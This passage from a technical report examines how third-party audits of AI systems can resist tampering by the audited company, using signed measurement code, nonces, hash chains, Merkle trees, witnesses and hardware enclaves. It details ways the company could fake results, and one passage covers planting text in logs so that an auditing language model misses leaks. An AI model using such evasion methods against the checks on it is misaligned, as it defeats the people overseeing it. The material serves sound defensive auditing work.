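Cost is one argument for ETSI's choice. Under the 2023 design, the auditor must verify the implementation again after every change, so a company that adjusts its scanner weekly would need a weekly review. Enclaves also require suitable hardware and engineers to adapt software to them. A small company might reasonably decide that the certificate is not worth the expense.

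AI systems also vary too much for one prescribed technology. A pattern search through text logs is a small program, whereas a robustness test may need a large suite of tools and a copy of the model. Knoblauch and Großmann concede that even their own scheme works poorly with federated learning, in which many devices or sites train a model together without pooling their data, because the measurements would also have to be distributed, placing a heavy burden on the user. ETSI's specification also has to serve companies that only assess themselves, and sealing code against its owner makes little sense when only the owner will read the result.

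One way to avoid these difficulties is to let the company choose its own technology but hold it legally liable for the outcome. Businesses already keep their own accounts on similar terms and can face penalties for falsifying them.

#### The case against

Liability deters a company from giving false evidence only if the company thinks it is likely enough to be caught. Suppose that losing the certificate would cost ACME €1 million and that being caught with false evidence would cost it €5 million in all. Cheating would then have the lower expected cost if the chance of detection was below 20%. Without better protection of the evidence, the company keeps most of the records that could prove its guilt. Better protection raises the chance of detection and so makes liability more effective.

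Customers may not be able to tell weak protection from strong. ETSI's sample report lists the system, the period, the result, the limit and a link to the evidence, but not how the company protected the measurement. A figure from an enclave would therefore look the same as one typed in by hand. The certificate should at least show whether it is based on an enclave measurement or a manual entry.

The argument from variety is a good reason not to require everyone to use enclaves. It only weakly supports omitting any requirement that measurement code resist tampering by its owner, because regulators of scales and meters have written such a requirement for a wide range of devices.

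### The comparison with scales and meters

A shopkeeper owns the scale that determines what customers pay. Legal metrology, the regulation of measurements used in trade and for other official purposes, therefore has to protect a measurement from the person who holds the instrument. The *Software Guide* (2026) from WELMEC, a cooperation between the metrology authorities of the EU and the European Free Trade Association, gives detailed advice on how to do this. The guide is not binding, but it interprets binding EU directives.

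WELMEC's *Software Guide* distinguishes "legally relevant" software, which affects whether a measuring instrument meets the directives, from everything else on the device. A scale's weight calculation is legally relevant, while a program that shows advertisements on its screen normally is not. The 2023 edition had a separate chapter on keeping the two kinds of software apart. The 2026 edition treats the other software as a possible route of attack. Examiners use a simple tool such as a text editor, or sophisticated tools if the instrument belongs to a higher risk class, to try to modify, delete or replace protected data.

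They also try to get into the administrator account. If they have the credentials, they use the account and check that any change to its settings leaves evidence. An interface inside ACME's pipeline cannot stop this attack, and WELMEC makes testing for it a routine part of the examination.

WELMEC accepts tamper-evident as well as tamper-resistant protection, provided that it is checked regularly for changes. The user must look at a physical seal from time to time, while an instrument with software protection must check itself. If the instrument finds an inadmissible change to its software or settings, it must switch off its display and indicate that the results are invalid. ETSI's specification does not require an altered scanner to stop reporting.

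WELMEC applies the same core requirement to water meters, taximeters and exhaust-gas analysers. A manufacturer can adopt a solution that the guides accept or design its own and justify it with a risk assessment. ETSI could take the same approach by requiring adequate protection against the auditee's administrators and leaving the method open.

Unlike a shopkeeper, who uses a scale that a manufacturer made and whose design an outside body can examine, ACME both writes and uses its scanner. A scale manufacturer can also spread the cost of an examination over thousands of identical scales, while ACME's scanner may serve one company and change with every release. WELMEC allows some software updates without a new verification, but the instrument must record the time of the update and the versions before and after.

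A scale is also easier to test. An inspector can place a certified one-kilogram weight on it and read the display, but there is no certified chatbot with a leak rate of exactly 0.5%. Planting known leaks in the logs would be the closest equivalent, but it would test only the scanner, not whether the logs are complete.

Also, a scale's sensor is inside the protected instrument, whereas ACME's scanner depends on a logging system that runs through the whole product. Sealing that system would prevent ACME from changing the product. Even a perfectly sealed scale gives a false weight if the shopkeeper rests a thumb on the pan, though a customer at the counter may notice. ACME could similarly distort the scanner's results through its choice of what to log, and its customers could not watch it do so.

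### How far anyone has tried the design

The fullest trial was in cloud security, under the EU-funded project EU-SEC. CORDIS's *The European Security Certification Framework*, the project's official report for July 2018 to December 2019, describes two pilots, one testing whether certification schemes could recognise each other's audits and the other testing continuous auditing.

Knoblauch and Großmann describe the second pilot in more detail. Banks and regulators needed to exchange sensitive personal data, so the project set up two services for this. Clouditor used each service's audit API to collect evidence about selected security requirements. After a successful evaluation, the certifying body issued a certificate.

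Clouditor fetched the evidence from the services, while in the later design for machine learning the auditee sends it. Fetching lets the auditor choose when to collect the evidence. One of the services also ran on Amazon's cloud, where Clouditor checked both the infrastructure and the service. When data about a disk's configuration comes from Amazon's systems, the service's operator has less opportunity to invent it, but there is no such outside source for ACME's leak rate.

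CORDIS puts the result at level 7 or above on the EU's nine-level technology readiness scale. Level 7 means that a prototype has worked in an operational environment. CORDIS also concludes that the framework meets the needs of sectors such as banking. The pilot is good evidence that the parties can connect their software and issue a certificate automatically. Neither CORDIS nor Knoblauch and Großmann report that anyone tried to obtain a certificate with false evidence.

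The trials with machine learning are more modest. By 2023, Knoblauch and Großmann had built an initial technical demonstration and extractors for Kubeflow and MLflow, two widely used tools for managing machine-learning pipelines. They planned a pilot with image recognition for maintaining energy infrastructure. In February 2025, Banse and colleagues were still preparing their four pilots, three with cloud services and one in the financial sector.

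A trial of the security claim would look more like WELMEC's examinations. ACME could give a team of testers the same rights as its own administrators and offer them a reward for getting an assistant certified that leaks on 0.9% of records. If they succeeded by entering a lower number into the audit API, the layers would have failed at their first boundary.

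## Sealing the measurement code and the record

ACME's administrators can edit the leak scanner at any time, so the auditor needs a way to detect changes. Knoblauch and Großmann propose sealing the measurement code. The auditor reviews it once and signs its hash, and the signature accompanies every submission. The protection is limited because nothing ties the signature to the figure submitted with it.

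### The sealing procedure

For the leak scanner, the procedure has six steps:

1. ACME packages the scanner in a container, together with its settings and libraries.
2. The auditor reviews the implementation.
3. The auditor hashes the code, the configuration and anything else that could change the measurement.
4. The auditor seals the container by signing the hash.
5. ACME sends the auditor's signature to the audit API with every submission. The auditor's software checks the signature before it evaluates the evidence.
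6. If ACME changes the scope or the implementation, the auditor reviews it again and takes a new fingerprint.

Knoblauch and Großmann add that the auditor must ensure ACME runs the same container the auditor sealed, but they don't explain how. Sending the signature can't ensure this. It proves that the auditor approved a container with a certain hash, but not that ACME ran that container this week or that the container produced this week's figure. The auditor made the signature, so it learns nothing new about ACME's server from receiving a copy every Monday.

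The seal is still useful against accidents. Suppose ACME's software hashes the installed scanner before each run and looks up the matching signature. If a programmer has deployed an update without a review, the software finds no matching signature and the submission fails.

A signature also remains mathematically valid after reviewers withdraw their approval of the code. If a second review shows that the first version of the scanner missed foreign phone numbers, ACME could keep using that version and sending its signature. The audit API therefore needs a list of currently approved hashes, or signatures that expire.

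### A weak exchange and a stronger one

Under this procedure, a weekly submission could look like this:

1. ACME sends two counts (60 leaks in 20,000 records), the container's hash and the auditor's signature on that hash.
2. The audit API checks the signature with the auditor's public key and finds it valid.
3. The auditor's software divides 60 by 20,000, gets 0.3% and records a pass.

If the scanner really found 180 leaks, ACME only has to change one number in the first message. It could even skip the scan and use a short script to send invented counts with a stored copy of the signature. If the auditor also wants the raw logs, ACME has to edit those to match.

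In a stronger exchange, the sealed scanner signs each result with its own private key, K:

1. The auditor's software sends a random number, n, that it has never used before.
2. The scanner reads the logs, computes their hash, d, and counts the leaks. This gives the result, r (180 in 20,000).
3. The scanner signs n, d and r together with its own hash, c. The signature is s = Sign(K; n, c, d, r).
4. ACME forwards the four values and s to the auditor.
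5. The auditor's software checks s with the public key that matches K. It also checks that n is the number it sent and that c is on the approved list. If ACME hands over the logs, the software hashes them and compares the result with d.

ACME can't change 180 to 60 now, because s would no longer match. It also can't pair the result with a different log, or resend last month's answer, because that answer contains a different n.

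Even experienced engineers can leave out the random number. WhatsApp has a feature that summarises messages with an AI model running in enclaves on Meta's servers. The user's phone checks the enclaves by remote attestation, so the phone is in the auditor's position and Meta is in ACME's. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), a security firm's review of the system, lists 28 issues, eight of them rated high in severity. One of those eight was that nothing in the attestation statements showed they were fresh. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), an attacker who broke into one enclave once could save its statement and keys, then use them on a fake server indefinitely. Before the launch, Meta added a random value from the phone's connection to every statement.

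The random number n doesn't show when the scanner counted the leaks. *RFC 9334*, a general design for remote attestation from the internet standards body IETF, notes that a device may have produced values long before it signed them. ACME's scanner could count the leaks in a week with few of them, store the result and sign it when n arrives a month later. The auditor therefore has to confirm in its review that the scanner starts counting only after it receives n. A signed time would help only if the scanner had a clock that ACME couldn't set, and the IETF warns that many enclaves have no clock of their own.

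The stronger exchange also lets ACME run the scanner 30 times on different samples, all with the same n, and forward only a passing answer. To expose this, the sealed environment could number its runs and include the number in the signed statement. If the auditor received run 58 one week and run 88 the next, it could ask about the 29 in between. The environment would have to prevent ACME from resetting the counter.

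### Who can use the signing key

The stronger exchange fails if ACME's administrator can read K. ACME can then combine the auditor's n, the approved hash c and the hash of a doctored log with an invented count of 60 leaks, and sign the message with K. The message passes every check even though the scanner never ran.

| What ACME does | Weak exchange | Stronger exchange, ACME can read K | Stronger exchange, only the approved scanner can use K |
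|---|---|---|---|
| Writes 60 leaks instead of 180 | Accepted | Accepted once ACME signs the false figure | Rejected |
| Reuses last month's answer | Accepted | Accepted once ACME signs it with the new n | Rejected |
| Runs an altered scanner | Accepted | Accepted if ACME writes in the approved hash | Rejected |
| Deletes 81 leaking records before the scan | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

An ordinary container can't keep K secret from ACME, because ACME's administrator can copy it from the container's files or memory. IETF's *RFC 9334* says that in many cases a device's owner, such as a mobile phone user, must not be able to extract or modify the device's signing keys. At the low end of the protections the RFC describes, the operating system separates programs and restricts administrator access. That doesn't protect the auditor here, because ACME is the administrator.

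Besides keeping K secret, the system must ensure that only the approved scanner can use it. A separate security chip can sign messages without releasing its key, but ACME could have it sign a false result unless the chip checks which program is making the request. The scanner's own report of its identity isn't sufficient, since an altered version could report the approved hash. A component outside ACME's control must compute c and decide whether the scanner may use K. This is the main reason to run the scanner in an enclave.

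The auditor must also be sure it has the right public key. If ACME generated a key pair on an ordinary laptop and registered the public key as the scanner's, it could sign whatever it liked. The auditor therefore needs proof that the private key exists only inside the sealed environment.

### How much to put under the seal

Suppose ACME makes 40 changes to its machine-learning pipeline in a month, and only two touch the measurement code. Knoblauch and Großmann would ideally run the whole pipeline in a container, a virtual machine or the cloud so the auditor can fingerprint all of it. Every change would then break the seal and require a new review. If each review took one working day, ACME alone would need two full-time auditors. It would also have to freeze its system during each review, which continuous certification was meant to avoid.

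Knoblauch and Großmann also describe a narrower seal that covers only the programs that extract the evidence and pass it on. This cuts reviews to two a month, but no auditor looks at the other 38 changes. One of them could make the logger skip long replies. The approved scanner would still work correctly, but it would miss any leaks in the skipped replies.

A compromise is to hash every version but review only some changes in advance. ACME would send the auditor the hash of each new version immediately, and the auditor would review any change to the scanner or the logger before it took effect. If four of the 38 changes touch the logger, the auditor would do six of these reviews a month. The auditor could inspect some of the other 34 changes afterwards, and ACME would have to produce the exact version matching each hash.

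Random inspections would discourage ACME from disguising a logger change as something else. If the auditor picks five of the 34 changes, a disguised change has a 15% chance of being inspected. At that rate, if ACME disguised one change every month for a year, the auditor would have an 85% chance of inspecting at least one. The auditor would still have to recognise that the change affected the logger.

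ETSI is more lenient and requires a new approval only after "significant changes" to the AI system, its data or the conformity specifications (the list of rules the system has to meet). It doesn't define "significant", and the rule doesn't mention the measurement code. The auditee also manages the procedure for updating its own measurements. This keeps the number of reviews manageable, but ACME could make its name detector less sensitive and treat the change as a minor adjustment.

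### Settings outside the hash

A container's hash normally covers the files inside it but not the options used to start it. ACME could set the container to read its list of personal-data patterns from a folder on the server instead of using the approved list. The hash would still match, but the scanner would search for the patterns ACME had put there.

Trail of Bits found this kind of gap in WhatsApp's system, which loaded a settings file after taking the fingerprint. A malicious Meta employee could have added the LD_PRELOAD setting, which makes a program load extra code before it starts. That code could have copied users' messages to another server while the phone's check still succeeded. On ACME's server, the same setting could load code that hides every third leak from the scanner.

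The fingerprint also omitted a description of the computer's hardware. The software that manages the virtual machines could have used that description to add a fake device with access to memory that should have been private. Meta now checks the description at startup, and any tampering with it changes the fingerprint.

Some settings have to vary. ACME's scanner needs a new date range every week, so a fixed hash can't cover it. Trail of Bits advises developers to either include a piece of data in the hash or treat it as hostile. Meta now treats its settings file as hostile. Its system accepts only letters, digits and a few symbols, and checks for dangerous settings such as LD_PRELOAD. ACME's scanner could also include the date range in the statement it signs, so the auditor can see whether the range covers the whole week.

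According to Trail of Bits, Meta would have found many of the faults in WhatsApp's system if it had tested how the system handled malicious input. Before signing, an auditor could run this kind of test by starting the scanner with an empty pattern list, an extra library and a date range of one hour, and refuse to seal any scanner that still produces a normal-looking signed result.

### Builds that others can reproduce

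People review source code, but computers usually run a packaged version of it, and the hash covers the package. If ACME builds the package, it can show the auditor clean source code and add a few lines before packaging. The auditor would then sign the hash of a program it hadn't read.

The auditor can avoid this by building the package from the source code it reviewed. The certification body, or a second auditor, would still have to trust the first auditor's build unless it is reproducible. With a reproducible build, anyone who packages the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same file, and therefore the same hash. Small differences, such as the time of the build or a newer version of a library, can change the hash. Trail of Bits reports that Meta had made progress but still found full reproducibility difficult.

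Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), an article from an industry body that writes standards for security hardware, argues that a software hash is meaningful only when tied to something real, such as an audit. To keep the work manageable, it proposes that a supplier either pay for one thorough audit that all its customers rely on or publish its code so that anyone can inspect it. A public log of the published versions prevents an operator from secretly using a different version, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone has read the code.

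WhatsApp's system has such a log. NCC Group (2025), another security firm that reviewed the system, reports that the internet company Cloudflare keeps the log, which covers signed enclave software and hashes of the instructions given to the AI model. ACME could have its scanner's pattern list logged in the same way, since the list can change the leak rate as much as the code can.

### Linking records in a hash chain

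Sealing the scanner doesn't protect the logs and past results, which ACME stores itself. A hash chain makes later changes to them detectable. The logger computes each record's hash from the record's content, its position in the log and the previous record's hash. For example, h₅ = H(record 5, 5, h₄), where H is a hash function such as SHA-256. If someone edits record 5, its hash changes, so h₆ and all later hashes no longer match.

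*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes an open-source library that keeps such a chain for AI-assisted work. The library records each step, from the source document to the model's output and a person's approval, and links it to the earlier steps behind it. Nakrani tested the library on 2,000 chains, 500 for each of four kinds of tampering: editing a field, swapping two entries, deleting an entry and inserting a forged one. The library detected all 2,000 changes. Nakrani regards this as confirmation that the software works as designed, since the mathematics of the chain guarantees the result.

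The protection adds little computing time. Recording an entry took about 22 microseconds, compared with 0.24 microseconds for a plain list, and checking a chain of 100,000 entries took 1.2 seconds. At that rate, checking ACME's 20,000 records would take about a quarter of a second.

The speed also helps a cheat. Nakrani states that AuditWeave alone can't defend against someone who controls the storage and recomputes the whole chain after a change. ACME controls its storage, so it could delete 81 leaking records, renumber the remaining 19,919 and rehash them all in less than a second at the speeds Nakrani measured. The new chain would pass every check. None of the 2,000 trials included this attack, which Nakrani places outside the library's scope.

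Secret keys can make it harder to rebuild a chain. *NovaFabric* (2026), which proposes a system for recording the work of AI agents, credits Schneier and Kelsey with a method that protects entries made before an attacker takes over the machine. The logger authenticates each entry with a secret key, then derives a new key from it and erases the old one. An intruder who breaks in during August can't recreate July's keys, but ACME could, because it ran the logger in July and may have kept a copy.

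### Checking one record with a Merkle tree

To check a single record against the end of a chain, the auditor needs the hash or content of every record after it. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, needs far less. The logger hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, called the root. For four records, R1 to R4, the tree looks like this:

```
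                 root = H(h12, h34)
                /                  \
       h12 = H(h1, h2)        h34 = H(h3, h4)
        /         \            /         \
  h1 = H(R1)  h2 = H(R2)  h3 = H(R3)  h4 = H(R4)
```

Suppose the auditor holds the root and wants to check R3. ACME supplies R3 and two hashes, h4 and h12. The auditor hashes R3 to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, and combines h12 with h34. If the result equals the root, R3 was in the log when the logger computed the root. If ACME has since blanked out a phone number in R3, the result won't match the root.

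A tree of 20,000 records has 15 levels above the records, so checking one record takes at most 15 hashes, or 480 bytes. The auditor doesn't have to see the other 19,999 records, which may contain customers' data. However, someone could identify a short record, such as a phone number, from its hash by trying every possible value. The logger can prevent this by adding a random value to each record before hashing it.

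The auditor can also use the tree to verify that ACME has only added records. If the log grows from four records to six, the new root is H(old root, h56), where h56 combines the hashes of the two new records. ACME supplies h56, and the auditor hashes it with the old root and compares the result with the new root. If ACME had changed or deleted any of the first four records, the two would not match. Logs of other sizes may need a few more hashes, but the check works the same way.

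ACME sometimes has to delete personal data, for instance at a customer's request. A tree or chain can allow this if it keeps the hash of the deleted content. AuditWeave, for example, can store a document's hash in place of the document. The auditor can then count the records whose content is missing. If 81 are missing and ACME can show only six deletion requests, the auditor can treat the other 75 as leaks, so ACME has good reason to keep its records.

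### Giving the root to an outside witness

A Merkle tree on ACME's server has the same weakness as a chain, because ACME can rebuild it and compute a new root. The defence is to give the root to someone else before ACME has a reason to change the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) observes that a log under the operator's control still requires trust in the operator. It lists several outside options, including public logs, blockchains, and timestamping services, which sign a hash together with the time. The auditor could also keep the root. In each case, the outside party receives a single hash and no customer data.

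The witness can expose only changes made after ACME sends the root. If ACME sends it every midnight, it has up to 24 hours to alter a record before the root covers it. Hourly roots reduce this to an hour. They work well against a company that discovers a bad leak rate at the end of the month and then edits the log, but they can't expose a script that removes phone numbers before the logger computes the first hash.

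ACME might also keep two logs, sending the root of the clean one to the auditor and the root of the full one to a regulator. Each log would pass its own checks. This is a known problem with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the digital certificates that identify websites. According to *NovaFabric*, the system's designers planned for users to compare the roots they had received but left the method for later. Syta and colleagues supplied a method in which a group of independent witnesses sign each root before anyone accepts it. If at least three of five witnesses had to sign, ACME couldn't get two conflicting roots approved unless at least one witness signed both.

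Some recent tools for AI records still lack this outside check. Nakrani leaves it for future work. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes a system that records AI policy decisions and has externally anchored verification keys but no public witness. *NovaFabric* does use witness signatures, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) combines a hash chain with Merkle trees whose roots are recorded on a blockchain.

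No witness can tell whether the original record was true or complete. Nakrani assumes that the software records events accurately when they happen, and *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. If ACME switches off logging for certain tickets, all five witnesses can still sign the root in good faith.

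## Running the measurement out of the auditee's reach

An enclave can ensure that only the approved scanner can use the signing key, without relying on ACME's word. Most of the passage headed "Trusted Execution Environment" (another name for an enclave) in Knoblauch and Großmann's paper describes the signed containers that ACME's administrator can open. The sealed environment they add is for the auditor's and certification body's software, which is safer on their own computers. The scanner needs an enclave more because it runs where ACME has administrator rights.

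### An attested measurement, step by step

For ACME's leak scanner, the procedure could look like this:

1. ACME starts an enclave and loads the package the auditor approved, with the scanner, its settings and its libraries.
2. The processor hashes the package as it loads and stores the hash, c, where ACME's software can't overwrite it.
3. The scanner creates a key pair inside the enclave. The private key, K, exists only in the enclave's encrypted memory.
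4. The processor signs a statement containing c, a hash of the scanner's public key and the auditor's fresh random number.
5. The auditor checks that the processor's signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer and compares c with the approved hash. If they match, the approved scanner holds K.
6. ACME feeds in the logs. The scanner counts 180 leaks in 20,000 records and uses K to sign the result together with a hash of the logs.
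7. ACME forwards the signed result, and the auditor checks it with the scanner's public key.

ACME can still refuse to forward the result, but if it changed the figure or the scanner, one of these checks would fail.

Step 4 depends on the software inside the enclave being able to add its own data to the signed statement. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that Intel's TDX, which turns a whole virtual machine into an enclave, allows 64 bytes for this. That is enough for a hash covering the public key and the random number. If the scanner left out the key, ACME could take a genuine statement, attach its own public key and sign a false figure with the matching private key.

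The signed result remains useful after the enclave shuts down. *CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) uses this arrangement to issue certificates about confidential datasets, models and software. Any third party can verify the certificates later, and they can cover facts that existed only during the computation, such as where it ran and how much energy it used. ACME's certification body could therefore check the scanner's signature itself instead of depending on the auditor's report for the figure, though it would still depend on someone's review of the code.

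### A working prototype: Attestable Audits

The leak test on the chatbot is harder to enclose than a log scan, because the model has to answer 20,000 prompts inside the enclave. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system for tests of this kind. They assume that the company won't show its weights to the auditor and that the auditor won't show its test data to the company, which could use it to cheat. Their design has six security goals:

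| Goal | How the design pursues it |
|---|---|
| Model verifiability | The signed statement contains hashes of the model's weights and code |
| Audit verifiability | The statement ties the result to an approved version of the test |
| Confidentiality | Weights and test data enter the enclave encrypted |
| Transparency | A public log holds the hashes and statements, and anyone can rebuild the enclave software |
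| Statelessness | Each user session starts in a fresh enclave with empty memory |
| Output verifiability | Each answer to a user comes with a statement naming the audited model and its score |

The threat model covers two kinds of attacker. One controls the network and can intercept, change or forge messages. The other has physical or administrator access and can copy memory, roll a machine back to an earlier state or learn secrets from side effects of the computation. Attacks that only stop the system from working are out of scope.

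The procedure has three stages, the first of which is optional. An enclave takes the full model and quantizes it, rounding its weights to fewer bits so that it needs less memory. The enclave then signs a statement linking the hashes of the two versions.

For the audit, the company and the auditor each check a fresh enclave's statement, then upload their encrypted material. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox so malicious code in the model or the test can't interfere with the enclave's records. It releases one aggregated score, such as 80 leaks in 20,000 answers, and a signed statement for the public log.

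In the last stage, customers use the model through another enclave. This enclave compares the model's hash with the one in the log and shuts down if they differ.

The audit stage also makes it harder for the company to repeat a test until it passes. Each new enclave creates new keys, and the auditor has to encrypt its test data for that enclave. If the company restarts the enclave to try for a better score, it needs another upload from the auditor.

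The paper's text says that the signed statement binds the audit result to the model and the test, but the printed pseudocode signs only the hashes of the model and the test and publishes the result separately. An implementation that followed the pseudocode literally would let the company replace a score of 0.6% with 0.4% as it leaves the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues say that the protocols omit details such as protection against replayed messages, so they aren't a complete specification for engineers.

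#### Results and cost

The prototype used Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology, and a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, XSum asks for summaries of news articles, and ToxicChat contains messages that may provoke toxic replies. They then repeated the tests without an enclave:

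| | Enclave, 4 CPU cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | No enclave, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of the model | 4-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers (MMLU) | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries (XSum) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
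| Toxic replies (ToxicChat) | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The paper's introduction gives the enclave's cost as 2.2 times that of CPU inference and 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but only the first figure includes the enclave. It compares the enclave with the same four cores running without one ($5.80 against $2.61). The second figure compares ordinary CPUs with the GPU ($2.61 against $0.12). The enclave actually cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

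Most of the factor of 2.2 came from renting a machine twice as large, because the host system needs its own cores. Encryption and isolation added little, since the enclave processed tokens only 10% more slowly than the same number of ordinary cores.

Suppose the chatbot's 20,000 test prompts and answers come to 2 million tokens. At these speeds, the enclave would need almost 13 days and the GPU less than three hours. The enclave would cost $116, probably less than an auditor's working day, but a weekly check can't take 13 days.

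Quantization is a more awkward problem. The signed statement proves that the quantized model came from the original, but not that both leak personal data equally often. The toxicity test can't settle this, because its rates of 2.4% and 2.6% on 500 prompts differ by only one reply. For a limit as tight as 0.5%, the company should test the version it deploys. Enclaves that include GPUs make that easier, and Schnabl and colleagues expected them to cut the overhead to as little as five times.

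### Audits with more than two parties

ACME's assistant may use a supplier's language model, while ACME has the logs and the auditor has a confidential list of test names. None of the three wants to show its material to the others. If each combination of parties had its own protocol, engineers would have to work out each time who trusts which enclave.

*Cove*, presented in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICML, instead assembles audits from reusable stages. Each stage is an attested computation, so a later stage can build on an earlier one without access to its private inputs. In ACME's case, an enclave could first test the supplier's model and sign the result. A second enclave would check that signature and the underlying hash, then scan the logs. This would strengthen ETSI's "chain of assurance", in which each company vouches for its own part, because the auditor could verify the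 supplier's part without a visit.

*Cove* describes three uses: running a model with attested capabilities, running a confidential benchmark, and letting two parties verify the capabilities of each other's models. Its open-source implementation runs on Intel TDX, and the end-to-end demonstration covers the confidential benchmark.

Putting everyone's programs in the same enclave creates another risk. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) criticizes an existing platform, Cocos AI, for this. The platform's attestation can cover a list of the programs and datasets in a joint computation, but its design does not inherently isolate the programs from one another. If ACME's adapter shared an enclave with the auditor's scanner, it might alter the scanner's memory. The auditor would have to review the adapter as strictly as the scanner, or insist on a barrier between them.

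#### A language model as the auditor

Some proposals put an auditing language model in the enclave. The company and the auditor agree on an open model, its instructions and the permitted output, and both sign the plan. The model can then read material that no outside person may see, and its output can be limited to, for example, one yes-or-no answer a week. A fixed program can enforce that limit whatever the model writes. Such a model could help with questions that no pattern search can answer, such as whether a reply reveals a customer's illness without naming it.

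The weakness is that the company could use its own copy of the model to search for a sentence that makes the model miss leaks, then plant that sentence in the logs. Attestation wouldn't expose this, because the approved model would still be running as approved. The plan can allow several models and choose one at random for each run, so that the planted text has to work on all of them. ACME's scanner has the same weakness, since it uses a language model to find names.

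Simpler arrangements have already worked. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic demonstrated how several organizations could inspect a piece of code and then run it on their private data, according to Lawfare.

### What GPU enclaves cost in 2026

*Attestable Audits* ran on CPUs and noted that GPU enclaves could not yet span several GPUs. Asad and Grunseid (2026) have since done this in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, running a model with 229 billion parameters in an enclave covering eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. The enclave reduced throughput by 1 to 3% with well-configured software and by 30 to 40% with standard software and poor settings. Training lost 10 to 13%. Their firm, Confidential.ai, appears to have a commercial interest in showing small losses, but they also report the bad configurations and explain the difference.

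The slowdown comes mainly from communication, because the processor and the GPUs have to encrypt what they send one another. Each command to a GPU took about 16 microseconds with the enclave and 3.5 without it. A test program that sent 181 separate commands for every step of text generation took 2.4 times as long in the enclave. After Asad and Grunseid bundled the commands into one, the slowdown fell to 4%. When a model is spread over several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them adds a delay that bundling can't remove.

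In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) found a larger loss on an older GPU in Google's cloud. Compared with running outside the enclave, throughput fell by 15.0% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 17.5% for one with 30 billion. They report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the loss by the enclave's lower speed. They had also switched off Secure Boot, a check on the software a machine starts with, so their figures don't describe a fully secured system.

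Even the higher loss matters little for a periodic audit. A leak test that takes 2 hours 45 minutes on an ordinary GPU would take about 3 hours 20 minutes in an enclave. The expense grows if all customers' requests go through an enclave, as in the last stage of *Attestable Audits*. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25% more capacity in that case. Neither benchmark measures the engineering work of moving a system into an enclave, which could easily cost a small company more than the computing time.

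### When the auditee owns the hardware

Cloud customers typically use enclaves to protect their programs from the company hosting those programs. In an audit, the party with a reason to cheat may own the machine, keep it in its building and have months to tamper with it. Enclave makers commonly exclude this situation from their guarantees.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, written for companies that run confidential workloads on their own infrastructure, promises protection from administrators who try to read memory or extract keys by ordinary means. It explicitly excludes physical attacks, side channels, and vulnerable code inside the enclave. Researchers have published attacks that broke enclave protections on hardware in their possession. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a response to one such publication, says physical attacks of this type remain out of scope. AMD's October 2025 bulletin takes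 the same position and says the company plans no mitigation.

An auditor should take this exclusion seriously because a successful attack would give ACME the key that its processor uses to sign attestation statements. ACME could then certify any figure as the output of the approved scanner, and the auditor's checks would all succeed, as they did when ACME could read K.

Academic designs often assume this problem away. Akkus and Rimac assume that the hardware's guarantees hold and that the data owner doesn't collude with the service operator. If ACME scans its own logs on its own server, it is both owner and operator, so the hardware is the only protection left. Schnabl and colleagues do include physical attackers and rely on memory encryption to stop them, though neither Intel nor AMD promises that much for its own enclaves. Their prototype was less exposed than this suggests, because its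 machines were in Amazon's data centres rather than with the company under audit.

An enclave at the auditee's site is still much better than an ordinary server, where one employee can change a number in a text file. To tamper with the enclave, the company needs specialists, equipment and several people who keep quiet. For a firm like ACME, fixing the leaks would probably be cheaper, but a company whose certificate is worth billions of dollars might find tampering worthwhile.

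#### Moving the machine to a third party

The auditor can require ACME to run the enclave in a data centre that ACME can't enter. But Rezabek and colleagues point out that an ordinary attestation statement shows which code is running, not where. ACME could rent a cloud machine to look compliant and run the scanner on a server in its basement.

*Proof of Cloud* closes this gap with a second chip. Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which records the software a machine started with, and the cloud provider can certify the TPMs in its buildings. The auditor asks the enclave and the TPM for statements containing the same fresh random number, then compares the startup measurements in the two. On rented machines whose software the tenant controls, the enclave's statement also contains a hash of the key that signs the TPM's statement, so ACME can't combine an enclave statement from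 its basement with a TPM statement from a genuine cloud machine. Rezabek and colleagues implemented this on Google Cloud with Intel TDX.

The auditor now has to trust the cloud provider's guards and certificates as well as the chip's manufacturer. The design doesn't cover tampering before the server reached the data centre, or hardware flaws unknown when it went into service. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider would lose far more from a damaged reputation than it could gain by attacking its own servers.

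That is convincing for ACME's leak rate, since a large cloud company has no reason to risk its business for one small customer's certificate. It is less convincing for the companies that signed the White House Accord. Google can't be the neutral host for an audit of its own models. Nvidia would also be an awkward case because its GPUs produce part of the attestation. Some cloud companies also own shares in AI developers that rent their machines.

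#### Inspecting the machine

If the hardware has to stay with the auditee, the auditor can inspect it, lock it in a sealed case and come back to check the seal. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) considers protective enclosures of different sizes for AI hardware, and mutual verification of hardware and code. States that distrust each other face the same problem as an auditor and a company, but the stakes are higher.

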